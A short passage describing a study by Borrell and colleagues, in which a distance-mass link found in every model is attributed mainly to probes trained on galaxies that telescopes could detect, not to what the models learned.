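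Borrell and colleagues found a link between distance and mass in every model, and attributed it mainly to this effect. Most of the models had learned nothing about galaxies beforehand, so the link probably came from the probes, which the researchers had trained on galaxies that the telescopes could detect.
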